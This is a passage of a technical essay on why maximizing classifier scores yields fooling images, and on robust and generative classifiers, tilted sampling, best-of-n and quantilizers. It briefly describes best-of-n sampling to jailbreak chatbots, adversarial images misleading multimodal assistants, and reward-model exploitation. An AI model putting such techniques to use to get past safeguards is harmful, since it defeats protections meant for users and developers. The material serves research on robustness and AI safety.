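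One remedy is to add the fooling images to the training set as their own category. With an ImageNet classifier, this lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. With a classifier of handwritten digits, however, evolution still produced meaningless images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, even after 15 rounds of retraining.

In June 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published the pictures that became known as DeepDream. Their program usually started from a photograph and strengthened whatever a chosen layer of the network already responded to, so a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became more like one. The results were full of eyes, dog faces and pagodas. Dogs appeared often because ImageNet has more than 100 categories for dog breeds. The parts were recognizable but did not form a plausible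 scene.

The team also maximized the scores of single categories, with a constraint that kept neighbouring pixels similar. The resulting images of dumbbells included muscular arms, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone lifting a dumbbell. An arm helps distinguish a dumbbell from other objects, even though it is not part of one.

### How newer models fare

Later classifiers are far more accurate than AlexNet, but people can still fool them in the same way. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolutionary experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (2015) and ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020. It also added a simpler search that starts with a black picture, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. Each method had about 50,000 trials per category, and the table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 categories.

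| Classifier | Evolved patterns | Evolved static | Dots on black | Share of picture changed by the dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 96.9% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.8% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 3.62% |

The transformer was the easiest to fool in most of the tests. When the team retrained the networks with fooling images as an extra category, the dots needed up to three times as many trials but again received median confidences of 97% or more. However, the team retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weaker defence than the full retraining done in 2014.

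According to *VITAL* (2025), most methods for showing people what a network has learned produce highly repetitive patterns, and their results become hard to interpret when the methods are applied to transformers and other complex networks.

Many current systems use CLIP-type models, which do not need a fixed list of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns a picture and a caption into two vectors. The score is the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the picture and caption are unrelated. In practice, a photograph and a fitting caption score only about 0.3, which leaves room for other images to score much higher.

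In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for a single image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings. They started from noise and raised the lowest of the ten similarity scores for 1,000 steps. The resulting image was unrecognizable but scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title, while the paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Another image, made for 25 ImageNet categories, outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs in those categories.

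The team linked this weakness to a gap between the regions where CLIP places pictures and captions. When they moved the regions closer together, the same image outscored only 3.2% of the photographs. But a new search against the modified model found an image that outscored 63.2%. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) also got noise-like patterns from plain gradient ascent on CLIP, although a modified search gave them recognizable pictures.

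Even a nearly blank picture can get a high score. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) placed coloured dots on a white picture, changing about 0.3% of its colour values. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, gave the dotted pictures an average similarity of 0.33 to the caption for their target category, compared with 0.27 for real photographs, and ranked that caption first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. DINOv3, a 2025 model that learns from pictures without captions, had the same weakness. Its score was a picture's similarity to the average of a category's photographs, and the median was 0.64 for the dotted pictures and 0.61 for real ones, though the mean was slightly higher for the real ones. Blending a dotted picture with a photograph of its target often gave a lower score than either alone, so the dots are not a faint sketch of the object.

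Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model could detect fooling images by their low density. This would probably fail for the dotted pictures, because image generators assign some of the highest densities to blank and simple pictures. Checking whether the density lies in the typical range, with both an upper and a lower limit, would be more likely to work.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated how varied these high-scoring images are. They ran many searches from fresh noise, stopped each at 90% confidence, and calculated the participation ratio of the results:

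(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λ are the variances along the main directions in which the images differ, so the ratio is roughly the number of directions with substantial variation. For a standard ResNet-50 it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while for real photographs of one category it was about 20. For CLIP, with a similarity threshold of 0.6, it was more than 135,000, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

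These figures partly reflect the starting points, since random noise varies in every direction. But the searches on such networks also ended very close to their starting points, so almost any image of random noise has another image nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat. The search leaves the noise in the image, much as it left v at 50 in the two-number example.

Adversarial examples can also mislead large multimodal chatbots. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that subtle changes designed to mislead public CLIP models also misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

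### Do other networks agree?

If an image scores high because of the true density ratio, other accurate classifiers should also score it high, but most should not if the score depends on one network's errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the evolved patterns. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, agreed on about 20%.

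Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found even less agreement. His program starts with a correctly classified photograph and raises the score for its true category, while requiring the image to differ from the original by at least a set amount. The objects dissolve into coloured noise, but the network still assigns the original label with nearly 100% confidence. Common detectors that flag low confidence caught none of these images. When he used one network to make them from ImageNet photographs, a second network gave the original label to only 10% of them, and to none when the changes were larger. Most of what kept the score high was therefore specific to the first network.

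The chatbot results and the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggest the opposite, because small changes to photographs often mislead several models at once. The density ratio and the particular network's errors probably both matter, but the network's errors seem to matter more for images far from any photograph.

Reznik and colleagues avoided noise by searching among the outputs of a GAN. They used four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and looked for images that two of them confidently put in different categories. Then they asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each classifier matched individual answers about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched those answers at least 85% of the time. The design fixes the four classifiers' average at 50%, because each answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers.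 Individual classifiers could still have scored further from 50%, and one with much more human-like boundaries would have scored noticeably higher than the others.

### Why a GAN discriminator does not measure how face-like a picture is

Soares's remark about the most face-like image could refer to a GAN's discriminator, which learns to tell real faces from generated ones. By the formula given earlier, the ideal discriminator's logit is log [ p_data(x) / p_G(x) ], which compares real faces with the generator's faces, not with cats, chairs or static.

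The picture a discriminator scores highest depends on the generator's current mistakes, and can change completely after a little more training. In a slightly changed version of the earlier example, real faces follow N(2,1) and the generator produces N(1.9,1). The ideal logit is then 0.1x − 0.195, which increases without limit as x increases. If the generator produces N(2.1,1) instead, the logit is −0.1x + 0.205, which increases without limit as x decreases. If the generator is exactly right, the logit is 0 everywhere, so no picture scores as more face-like than any other.

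In practice the discriminator can usually still distinguish many generated pictures from photographs, so its score is not flat. But it does so mostly by detecting the generator's remaining flaws, such as mismatched earrings or unnatural texture. Its training included almost no cartoons or static, except perhaps in the generator's first crude attempts, and nothing in later training keeps their scores low.

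Training the generator further against a frozen discriminator turns a GAN into a maximizer. Normally the discriminator adapts to each new flaw and pushes the generator back towards real faces. Without that correction, the generator does best by turning every list of random numbers into the one picture the discriminator scores highest, as Luke Metz and colleagues pointed out in their 2016 work on "unrolled" GANs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned in the original 2014 GAN paper that if the generator trains too long without an update to the discriminator, many different random inputs will give the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". In the one-dimensional example, with the discriminator frozen, a generator that starts at 1.9 moves right, passes 2 and keeps going.

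Metz's team tested their explanation on a toy dataset of eight clusters arranged in a ring. With standard training, the generator jumped from one cluster to another and never covered them all. When each update accounted for how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps, the generator spread out over all eight.

This is good evidence that the generator loses variety, but weaker evidence of how the pictures would look. StyleGAN2 cannot produce every possible picture, and its weights change gradually, so for a while it might keep making faces with some features exaggerated. But its discriminator is a neural network and presumably has adversarial examples, which it cannot learn to reject if it is frozen. Developers run into the same problem when they fine-tune an image generator against a fixed reward model.

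## When maximizing a score does give recognizable images

A search for high CLIP scores can produce recognizable images, even though CLIP also gives high scores to noise. Fort and Whitaker used CLIP to make recognizable pictures of volcanoes, city skylines and national flags without a generative model. They did this by changing how the search moves through the space of pictures. Other researchers got recognizable results with an ordinary search by changing how they trained the classifier.

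### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Plain gradient ascent adjusts every pixel separately. Fort and Whitaker's method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, instead builds the picture from components of many sizes, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224. It enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(P_r) )

P_r is the component with r × r pixels. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Each step of the search then works as follows:

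1. Add up the components to get a picture somewhat larger than needed, 336 pixels on a side.
2. Make 32 copies. Shift each one at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, crop it to 224 × 224, and add random noise to its pixels.
3. Score every copy by its similarity to the caption, using three CLIP models.
4. Average the gradients over the copies and models, and move all the components in the direction that raises the score.

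The search stops after 100 steps, which take seconds on one graphics card.

The 224 × 224 component could produce practically any picture by itself, including the noise that fools CLIP, so the smaller components don't rule anything out, but they do change which pictures the search reaches. If enlarging a component copies its pixels, the gradient for one colour of the 1 × 1 component is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels in that colour. This sum is 50,176 times as large as a single gradient if the gradients all agree, but typically only 224 times as large if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel. Broad changes that raise the score therefore happen quickly, while fine patterns, which only the larger components can hold, build up more slowly. This is at best part of the explanation, and Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that they have no complete theory of why the method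 works.

They compared three versions of the search. Plain pixel ascent gave the usual noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra CLIP models gave the picture some structure, but it was still incoherent. Only the full method, which also uses components of all sizes, produced a natural-looking picture. Those components aren't enough without the shifts and noise. One CLIP model is sufficient, and the other two improve the results only slightly. However, some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and they judged the pictures by eye.

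Direct Ascent Synthesis measures the power spectrum of its pictures, which describes how much of a picture's contrast lies in broad shapes and how much in fine detail. In photographs, power typically falls as 1/f², where f is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Power falls at about the same rate in Direct Ascent pictures, while white noise has a flat spectrum. This is weak evidence of realism, because a cloudy texture with no objects can have the same spectrum. Part of the decline also comes from how the pictures are built, since the enlarged small components add contrast only to the broader shapes.

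The search also tends to spell out the caption instead of drawing what it describes, because CLIP gives high scores to pictures of written words. Building the picture from components of many sizes doesn't prevent this, since a picture of the word "volcano" in large letters is perfectly coherent. Fort and Whitaker had to correct for it by hand, subtracting from the score 0.3 times the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", or 0.6 times in some runs. They used similar corrections to discourage overlapping images and to encourage the look of rendered 3D graphics.

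### The same search inside a language model

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that takes both text and pictures. They tested whether the model represents a word and a picture of the same thing in similar ways. For each word, they recorded the activity in one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. They then searched for a picture whose activity in that layer pointed in the same direction, using 600 steps for each picture. They did this for more than 100 concepts, in seven of the model's 34 layers.

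GPT-5, which had no part in the search, then guessed what the pictures showed. When told the category, it recognized more than half of the animals from layer 1, along with about 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. There are only four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals. It recognized almost none of the famous people at any layer. Wybitul and colleagues add that people would find many of the pictures GPT-5 recognized hard to recognize, and that many contained written words instead of the thing itself.

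In layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in nearly all the categories that had worked earlier. The team separately compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In roughly the same middle layers, both vectors were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs, which may explain the drop. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, didn't show this reversal, and its animal pictures stayed recognizable in the middle layers. Favouring natural-looking pictures in the search evidently can't make up for a score that ranks noise above photographs.

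### Classifiers trained on adversarial examples

The other approach changes the classifier and leaves the search almost as it was. Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its average loss L(x, y), which measures how badly it predicts the label y for the picture x. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss near each picture:

average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

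At every training step, an inner search looks for the small change δ to the image that increases the network's loss the most, and the network then learns from the altered image.

This discourages the network from using faint patterns. Suppose some fine texture has the value +0.01 in photographs of faces and −0.01 in all others. An ordinary classifier can combine thousands of such clues into a confident answer. But if the inner search can shift each value by 0.02, it can make every clue point to the wrong category. The network does better by relying on larger features, which a small change can't reverse. Raising its face score then requires visible changes.

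Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to make pictures. They trained a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with changes of size up to 3, which for a 224 × 224 picture averages about two brightness levels out of 255 per value. To make a picture of a given category, they:

1. calculated the mean and covariance of the category's photographs at reduced resolution,
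2. drew a random starting picture from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance, and
3. raised the category's score for 60 steps, staying within a distance of 40 from the starting picture.

The results were varied and mostly recognizable, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. The random start provides the variety, as well as the category's usual colours and broad layout. The limit of 40 allows an average change from that start of only about 26 brightness levels per value.

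In another experiment, though, the limit hardly mattered. The team started from photographs and raised the score of a different category, using a classifier for nine broad groups of animals. The search could move up to 300 from each photograph, and two pictures of that size can be at most 388 apart. The results still resembled the target category. This is good evidence that much of the realism came from the classifier's training, although the searches started from real photographs.

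Adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on faint clues, but it can still rely on large irrelevant ones. Santurkar and colleagues also trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, using a variant of adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel value. The classifier apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so raising the "horse" score of a zebra picture did not turn the zebra into a horse. They suggest fixing this with richer training data.

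*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later confirmed that raising a category's score produces meaningful features with a robust classifier, but imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary one. *MAGIC* (2022) made pictures with a "quasi-robust" classifier, which was trained against smaller changes so that it would keep more of its accuracy. It also cites a conjecture that adversarial training keeps a classifier's gradients closer to the region that contains natural images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) goes further and describes adversarial training as a way of learning a probability model.

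### Classifiers that also learn a density

An ordinary classifier's probabilities don't change if the same number is added to all its logits for a picture. Training therefore leaves that number free. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used it to store how common the picture is:

p(x) = (1/Z) Σ exp(logit_y(x)), summed over the categories y

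The result is a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its training raises log p(y|x) + log p(x), so the network has to classify each training picture correctly and also give it a high density.

The total Z is as intractable as before, so training compares real pictures with pictures drawn from the model. To draw them, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original version starts from a store of earlier results and makes about 20 small moves towards higher density per update, adding random noise to each move. Training then raises the density of the real pictures and lowers that of the generated ones. If the model gives a high density to some kind of static, these moves can reach it and training can then lower its density, whereas the training of an ordinary classifier includes no such correction.

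Grathwohl and colleagues reported that a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 also generated pictures comparable to those of recent GANs. These pictures are approximate samples, not maxima, because noise is added at each step. So one can either maximize the network's classifier score or sample from the distribution it defines, but only sampling depends on the density it has learned.

### Classifying by removing noise

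A diffusion model can also be a classifier without any change to its weights. Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) from p(x|y), so the task is to find out under which label the picture is most likely. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, did this by comparing denoising errors:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Give the diffusion model the noisy picture with each candidate label in turn, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and let it predict the noise.
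3. Record the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with other noise and other noise levels, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The average error e_y approximates −log p(x|y), apart from a constant. If all labels are equally common beforehand, then

p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ exp(−e_k), summed over all labels k

For example, average errors of 100 for "dog" and 102 for "cat" give odds of exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of "dog". The error varies much more with the particular noise than with the label, so the method uses the same noise for every label and compares the differences.

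This classifier, using Stable Diffusion and no training on the test categories, was 58.9% accurate on ImageNet. An early CLIP model reached 58.2% and a much larger one 76.8%. A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet got 77.3%, about the same as a ResNet-50 at 77.6%. It was right 19.6% of the time on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers usually get wrong, compared with 9.4% for the best ordinary network tested. But classifying one picture among ImageNet's 1,000 categories with Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds.

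*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested whether such classifiers classify pictures as people do, using pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a dog filled with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 99% for Google's Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, which generates pictures piece by piece without diffusion. People averaged 96%, and a ResNet-50 scored 21%. Of the models tested, Imagen made mistakes most like people's, although people's mistakes matched each other's much more closely.

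Much of this shape bias may come from the noise. Adding diffusion-style noise to the pictures used to train and test an ordinary ResNet-50 raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. Noise hides fine texture before it hides shape. The change also lowered the model's accuracy on unusual pictures from 56% to 43%, so a high shape bias doesn't by itself make a classifier better. Diffusion noise also can't explain Parti's 92% shape bias. Jaini and colleagues note that the models differed in data, size and text encoders, which makes it hard to isolate a single cause.

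A more general reason to expect generative classifiers to use more of the picture is that a model of p(x|y) has to account for everything in it. If the background is enough to identify most training pictures, an ordinary classifier soon has little left to learn from them. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tested this on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. In the group of pictures where each method did worst, a diffusion classifier was 79.4% accurate, while the best of four ordinary methods reached 32.9%.

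They also trained otherwise identical text models to recognize toxic comments. Learning p(y|x) alone gave 35.7% accuracy in the worst group, and learning p(x) alongside it did not help (35.4%). A classifier can evidently learn what its inputs look like without using that knowledge to classify them. Learning p(x|y) raised worst-group accuracy to 61.4% but lowered overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%.

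### How robust generative classifiers are

A generative classifier can still have adversarial examples. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attacked several kinds of classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures. One attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Another, StAdv, slightly distorted the picture's geometry, and none of the classifiers below had trained against it. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier still got right.

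| Classifier | No attack | Changed values | Distorted geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best result for changed values | 93.4 | 70.9 | 2.9 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 8.2 | 0.05 |
| SBGC, another generative classifier | 95.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 93.6 |
| Diffusion classifier with a density step | 89.9 | 75.7 | 89.5 |

Before classification, the density step raises the picture's estimated density in five small moves, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. This usually moves an attacked picture back towards ordinary pictures. A larger limit gave worse results, probably because the adjustment sometimes turned the picture into one from another category.

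The team also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would resist 100% of the attacks based on changed values. But they defined the ideal model as the one with the lowest error on the training and test pictures together. That model has effectively memorized the test pictures with their labels, so it only has to recognize slightly altered copies.

The guarantees are firmer for smaller changes. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that a version of the diffusion classifier gives the right answer for more than 70% of CIFAR-10 pictures under any change within a distance of 0.5. In these pictures, that distance is an average change of about two brightness levels per color value.

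JEM was less robust than early reports claimed. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) measured 6.11% accuracy under a standard attack. Adding adversarial training raised this to 30.55% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.9% to 85.16%. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a three-way trade-off between accuracy, robustness and the ability to generate pictures, and reports better results from training on the joint distribution of ordinary and adversarial pictures.

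All these attacks start from a photograph and change it slightly, so they don't test a search that starts from noise and can go anywhere. Even a perfect generative classifier would be vulnerable to such a search. In the one-dimensional example, its face score is still 4x, so the search still increases x without limit. The classifier also has a separate estimate of p(x|face) that would reveal the problem, but the score uses only the ratio of the two densities.

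### Recognizable is not the same as typical

When Direct Ascent Synthesis and plain pixel ascent use the same CLIP model and caption, the difference in their results must come from the search. The subject still has to come from CLIP, since nothing in the search describes a volcano. With robust classifiers, more of the realism comes from the classifier itself, although the starting pictures help. There is no evidence that the search reached the highest possible score in either case. Fort and Whitaker say that the pictures matching a caption include both interpretable images and noise-like patterns. Their method tends to produce interpretable images, but some of the noise-like patterns may well score higher.

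Santurkar's team is the only one of the two to have compared its pictures with real ones statistically, using two common measures. The Inception Score gives a standard classifier the generated pictures and calculates

exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

The Inception Score is high if the Inception classifier is confident about each picture and the set covers many categories. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading GAN of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares the overall distribution of features in generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The robust classifier's pictures had an FID of 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

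The team's explanation is that its pictures are "essentially adversarial examples", which often make other classifiers confident too. A picture can show its category clearly and still differ from photographs in ways that FID detects.

The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen even with a perfect classifier. If we draw starting points from the face distribution N(2,1) and move each by at most 1 to maximize the face score, 4x, every point moves right by 1, so the results follow N(3,1). Nearly all are still plausible faces, but half lie beyond x = 3, compared with 16% of ordinary faces. If the limit is 8, the results are centred on x = 10, where ordinary faces practically never occur.

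## Sampling weighted by a score: tilted distributions and best-of-n

Limiting how far each picture can move keeps a search close to its starting points. Another approach limits how far the whole distribution moves. The user still draws random pictures, but from a version of the generative model's distribution altered to make high-scoring pictures more common.

### Trading score against KL divergence

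Let p be the distribution a generative model has learned, and r(x) the score of a picture x. The aim is a new distribution q whose samples score well on average, without moving far from p. One way to express this is to choose the q that maximizes

average over x from q of r(x) − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

A large β makes moving away from p cheap. (Many papers multiply the divergence by β instead of 1/β, so their β is 1 divided by this one.)

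Multiplying everything by β doesn't change which q is best. With the divergence written out, this gives

average over x from q of [ βr(x) − log( q(x)/p(x) ) ]

Now let p_β(x) = p(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr(x)) over samples from p. Substituting this turns the expression into

log Z − KL(q‖p_β)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best q is therefore the tilted distribution p_β. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula for the ideal result of several methods for training language models on human preferences.

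At β = 0 the factor exp(βr(x)) is 1 everywhere, so tilted sampling is the same as sampling from p. As β grows, the samples concentrate on the highest-scoring pictures that p can produce. If p gives static zero probability, the tilted distribution does too, whatever the value of β. But if p gives every picture some density, however small, the limit as β grows is the same as maximizing r over all pictures.

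Ordinary conditioning is a special case of tilting. By Bayes' rule, p(x|face) is proportional to p(x) × p(face|x), which is the tilt of p with log p(face|x) as the score and β = 1. Raising β above 1 further favours pictures to which the classifier assigns a high probability of being a face. Guidance in diffusion models has a similar effect, and *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) analyses one popular form of it as alternating denoising and sharpening steps.

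In the one-dimensional example, faces follow N(2,1). We use x as the score, which is the face score 4x divided by 4. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(βx) and completing the square gives N(2 + β, 1), so the tilt shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. The KL divergence between the tilted and original distributions is β²/2 nats. With β = 1 the result is N(3,1), the same distribution that came from moving every face right by 1.

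### Best-of-n

Nobody can calculate p_β exactly for a real image generator. Best-of-n is a much simpler way to get higher scores. It draws n pictures, scores them all and keeps the best, without gradients or retraining.

Let F(x) be the share of ordinary draws that score below x. For x to win, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must score lower, so the density of winners is

n F(x)^(n−1) p(x)

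The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore log n + (n − 1) log F(x). Among winners, log F(x) averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat, though many papers quoted it as exact for language models. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n gives the better one almost every time as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate for pictures because they almost never repeat.

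The table applies both methods to the one-dimensional example. The last column shows the tilt that has the same KL divergence as best-of-n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Mean score, best-of-n | Mean score, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 3.54 | 3.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.51 | 4.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.24 | 5.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.85 | 6.05 |

The tilt has the higher mean in every row because no other distribution gets a higher average score for the same divergence, but the difference is small. Returns also diminish quickly. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the mean by only 1.3.

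### One badly scored input

The two methods behave very differently when the score has a rare but large error. Suppose p also produces one degenerate input with a probability of 10^−12, and the classifier wrongly gives it a score of 22, which is 20 standard deviations above the mean. Under the tilt, its weight relative to all the ordinary faces together is

10^−12 × exp(20β − β²/2)

At β = 1 the degenerate input makes up 0.03% of the samples, and at β = 1.2 it makes up 1.3%. It is as common as ordinary faces at β ≈ 1.43, makes up 96% of the samples at β = 1.6, and makes up practically all of them at β = 2. Ordinary faces become more common again above β ≈ 38.6, but only because a bell curve has no upper limit and so includes some faces that score more than 22. As β rises slowly from 1, the faces improve a little, and then quite suddenly almost every sample is the same bad input.

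Best-of-n can't do this with a realistic number of draws, because the density ratio n F(x)^(n−1) is never more than n. With 100 draws, the chance of getting the degenerate input is at most one in ten billion. A 63% chance of drawing it at least once requires about 10^12 draws, which would take 32 years at 1,000 pictures per second.

The KL divergence does not show this difference. At the same divergence as best-of-100, 3.6 nats, the best tilted distribution gives the degenerate input about 12% of the probability. The distribution's mean score rises to about 5.5, so someone looking only at the score and the divergence would think the distribution had improved. KL divergence can stay small even when one input becomes 100 billion times more likely, because it is an average of log ratios.

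An intermediate method is to draw N pictures and choose one at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr(x)). As N grows, this approaches the exact tilt, and as β grows, it approaches best-of-N. For any finite N, the degenerate input can't be chosen unless it is among the N draws. Approximating a tilt this way is therefore much safer than the formula for the exact tilt suggests. Following the score's gradient, or fine-tuning the generator to raise the score, doesn't have this limit.

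### The best of 10,000 StyleGAN faces

An argument about face generators on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, relies on this property of best-of-n. One commenter had described an AI that chooses among possible futures h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where U is how much the AI values a future and T is a small number. This is a tilted distribution with β = 1/T and an original distribution that gives every action equal probability.

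Another commenter compared this with pictures. Sampling pictures in proportion to the exponential of a weak classifier's face score would be dangerous, because adversarial examples can have absurdly high scores. But the commenter bet that if someone drew 10,000 pictures from a StyleGAN2 or diffusion model and kept the five with the highest scores, all five would still be faces.

The bet is good if the generator almost never produces non-faces. Let B again be the set of pictures nobody would accept as a face, and suppose that one draw in 100 million falls in B. Then the chance that any of the 10,000 draws falls in B is at most 1 in 10,000. This is true even if the classifier gives every picture in B the highest possible score, because there would still almost never be one to choose.

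However, if one draw in 1,000 falls in B, about ten of the 10,000 pictures will too, and a bad enough classifier could put them in all five places. The argument therefore depends on how often the generator fails, which a casual look at its output doesn't show. A person could inspect 1,000 faces and find nothing wrong even if the generator fails once in 2,000 draws.

Some evidence from language models suggests that random sampling is very unlikely to produce adversarial inputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated search to find text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The highest-scoring string they found had a log probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot Llama 2, so random sampling would need roughly 10^582 draws to produce it. It scored only 1.9 points above the chatbot's average. If adversarial pictures are even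 close to that improbable under StyleGAN, 10,000 draws are far too few to find one.

Other failures are far more common. Beirami and colleagues mention work that uses best-of-n to jailbreak language models, or get outputs their developers tried to prevent. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who takes 10,000 samples and keeps the most harmful one will almost certainly get a forbidden answer.

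The commenter who had described the AI agreed about the faces but said the argument had a limit. Choosing one picture from 10,000 is about 13 bits of selection, since 2^13.3 is about 10,000. This is safe if getting an adversarial example out of the generator takes more bits than that, but users might select more than once.

For example, a developer could train a new generator on the winners and repeat the process. Suppose, as an idealization, that each new generator exactly matches the distribution of winners from the previous round. The probability of the degenerate input from the earlier example would then rise from 10^−12 to 10^−8 after one round of best-of-10,000 and to 10^−4 after two. In the third round, that input would win 63% of the time. A real generator would learn from a limited number of winners, which would probably not include that exact input, but it could pick up smaller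 errors that many of the winners shared.

The factor of n also applies only if the draws are random. It no longer holds if a program uses gradients to adjust StyleGAN's 512 input numbers until the face score is as high as possible. The generator still restricts what the pictures can look like, but the search can lead directly to failures that random draws would very rarely produce.

### Quantilizers

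In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this kind of protection for AI systems in the form of a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the actions that some trusted source might take, such as a person doing the same job, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring action. With q = 1%, it chooses among the best-scoring 1% of what that person might do, with the same relative frequencies as the person would.

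No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. So the quantilizer causes at most 1/q times as much harm on average as the trusted source does, however badly the score reflects that harm, and even if nobody knows in advance what the harm would be. For example, if a person causes a disaster once in a billion actions, a quantilizer that samples from that person's actions with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10 million.

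In the one-dimensional example, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of faces has a mean score of 4.67, compared with 4.51 for best-of-100. Both make any input at most 100 times as likely as under the original distribution. The quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that limit, just as the tilt does for a given KL divergence. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats here, which is higher than for best-of-100. Picking one of the top five of 10,000 StyleGAN faces at random comes close to a quantilizer with q = 1/2,000.

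A LessWrong commenter raised two objections to using a quantilizer for planning. First, the trusted distribution needs a source, and if the system updates it by learning which plans worked, any errors in judging success will affect the distribution. Second, a quantilizer only lets its users trade safety for ability. If a person would come up with some useful plan once in 10^15 attempts, finding it requires a q of around 10^−15, and the guarantee then allows 10^15 times the ordinary level of harm. The bound still holds despite these objections, but they make it most useful for jobs that people already do fairly well.

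### When the errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues treat a score as the sum of the true quality V and an error X. They find that the effect of increasing the pressure to score highly depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1, is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed.

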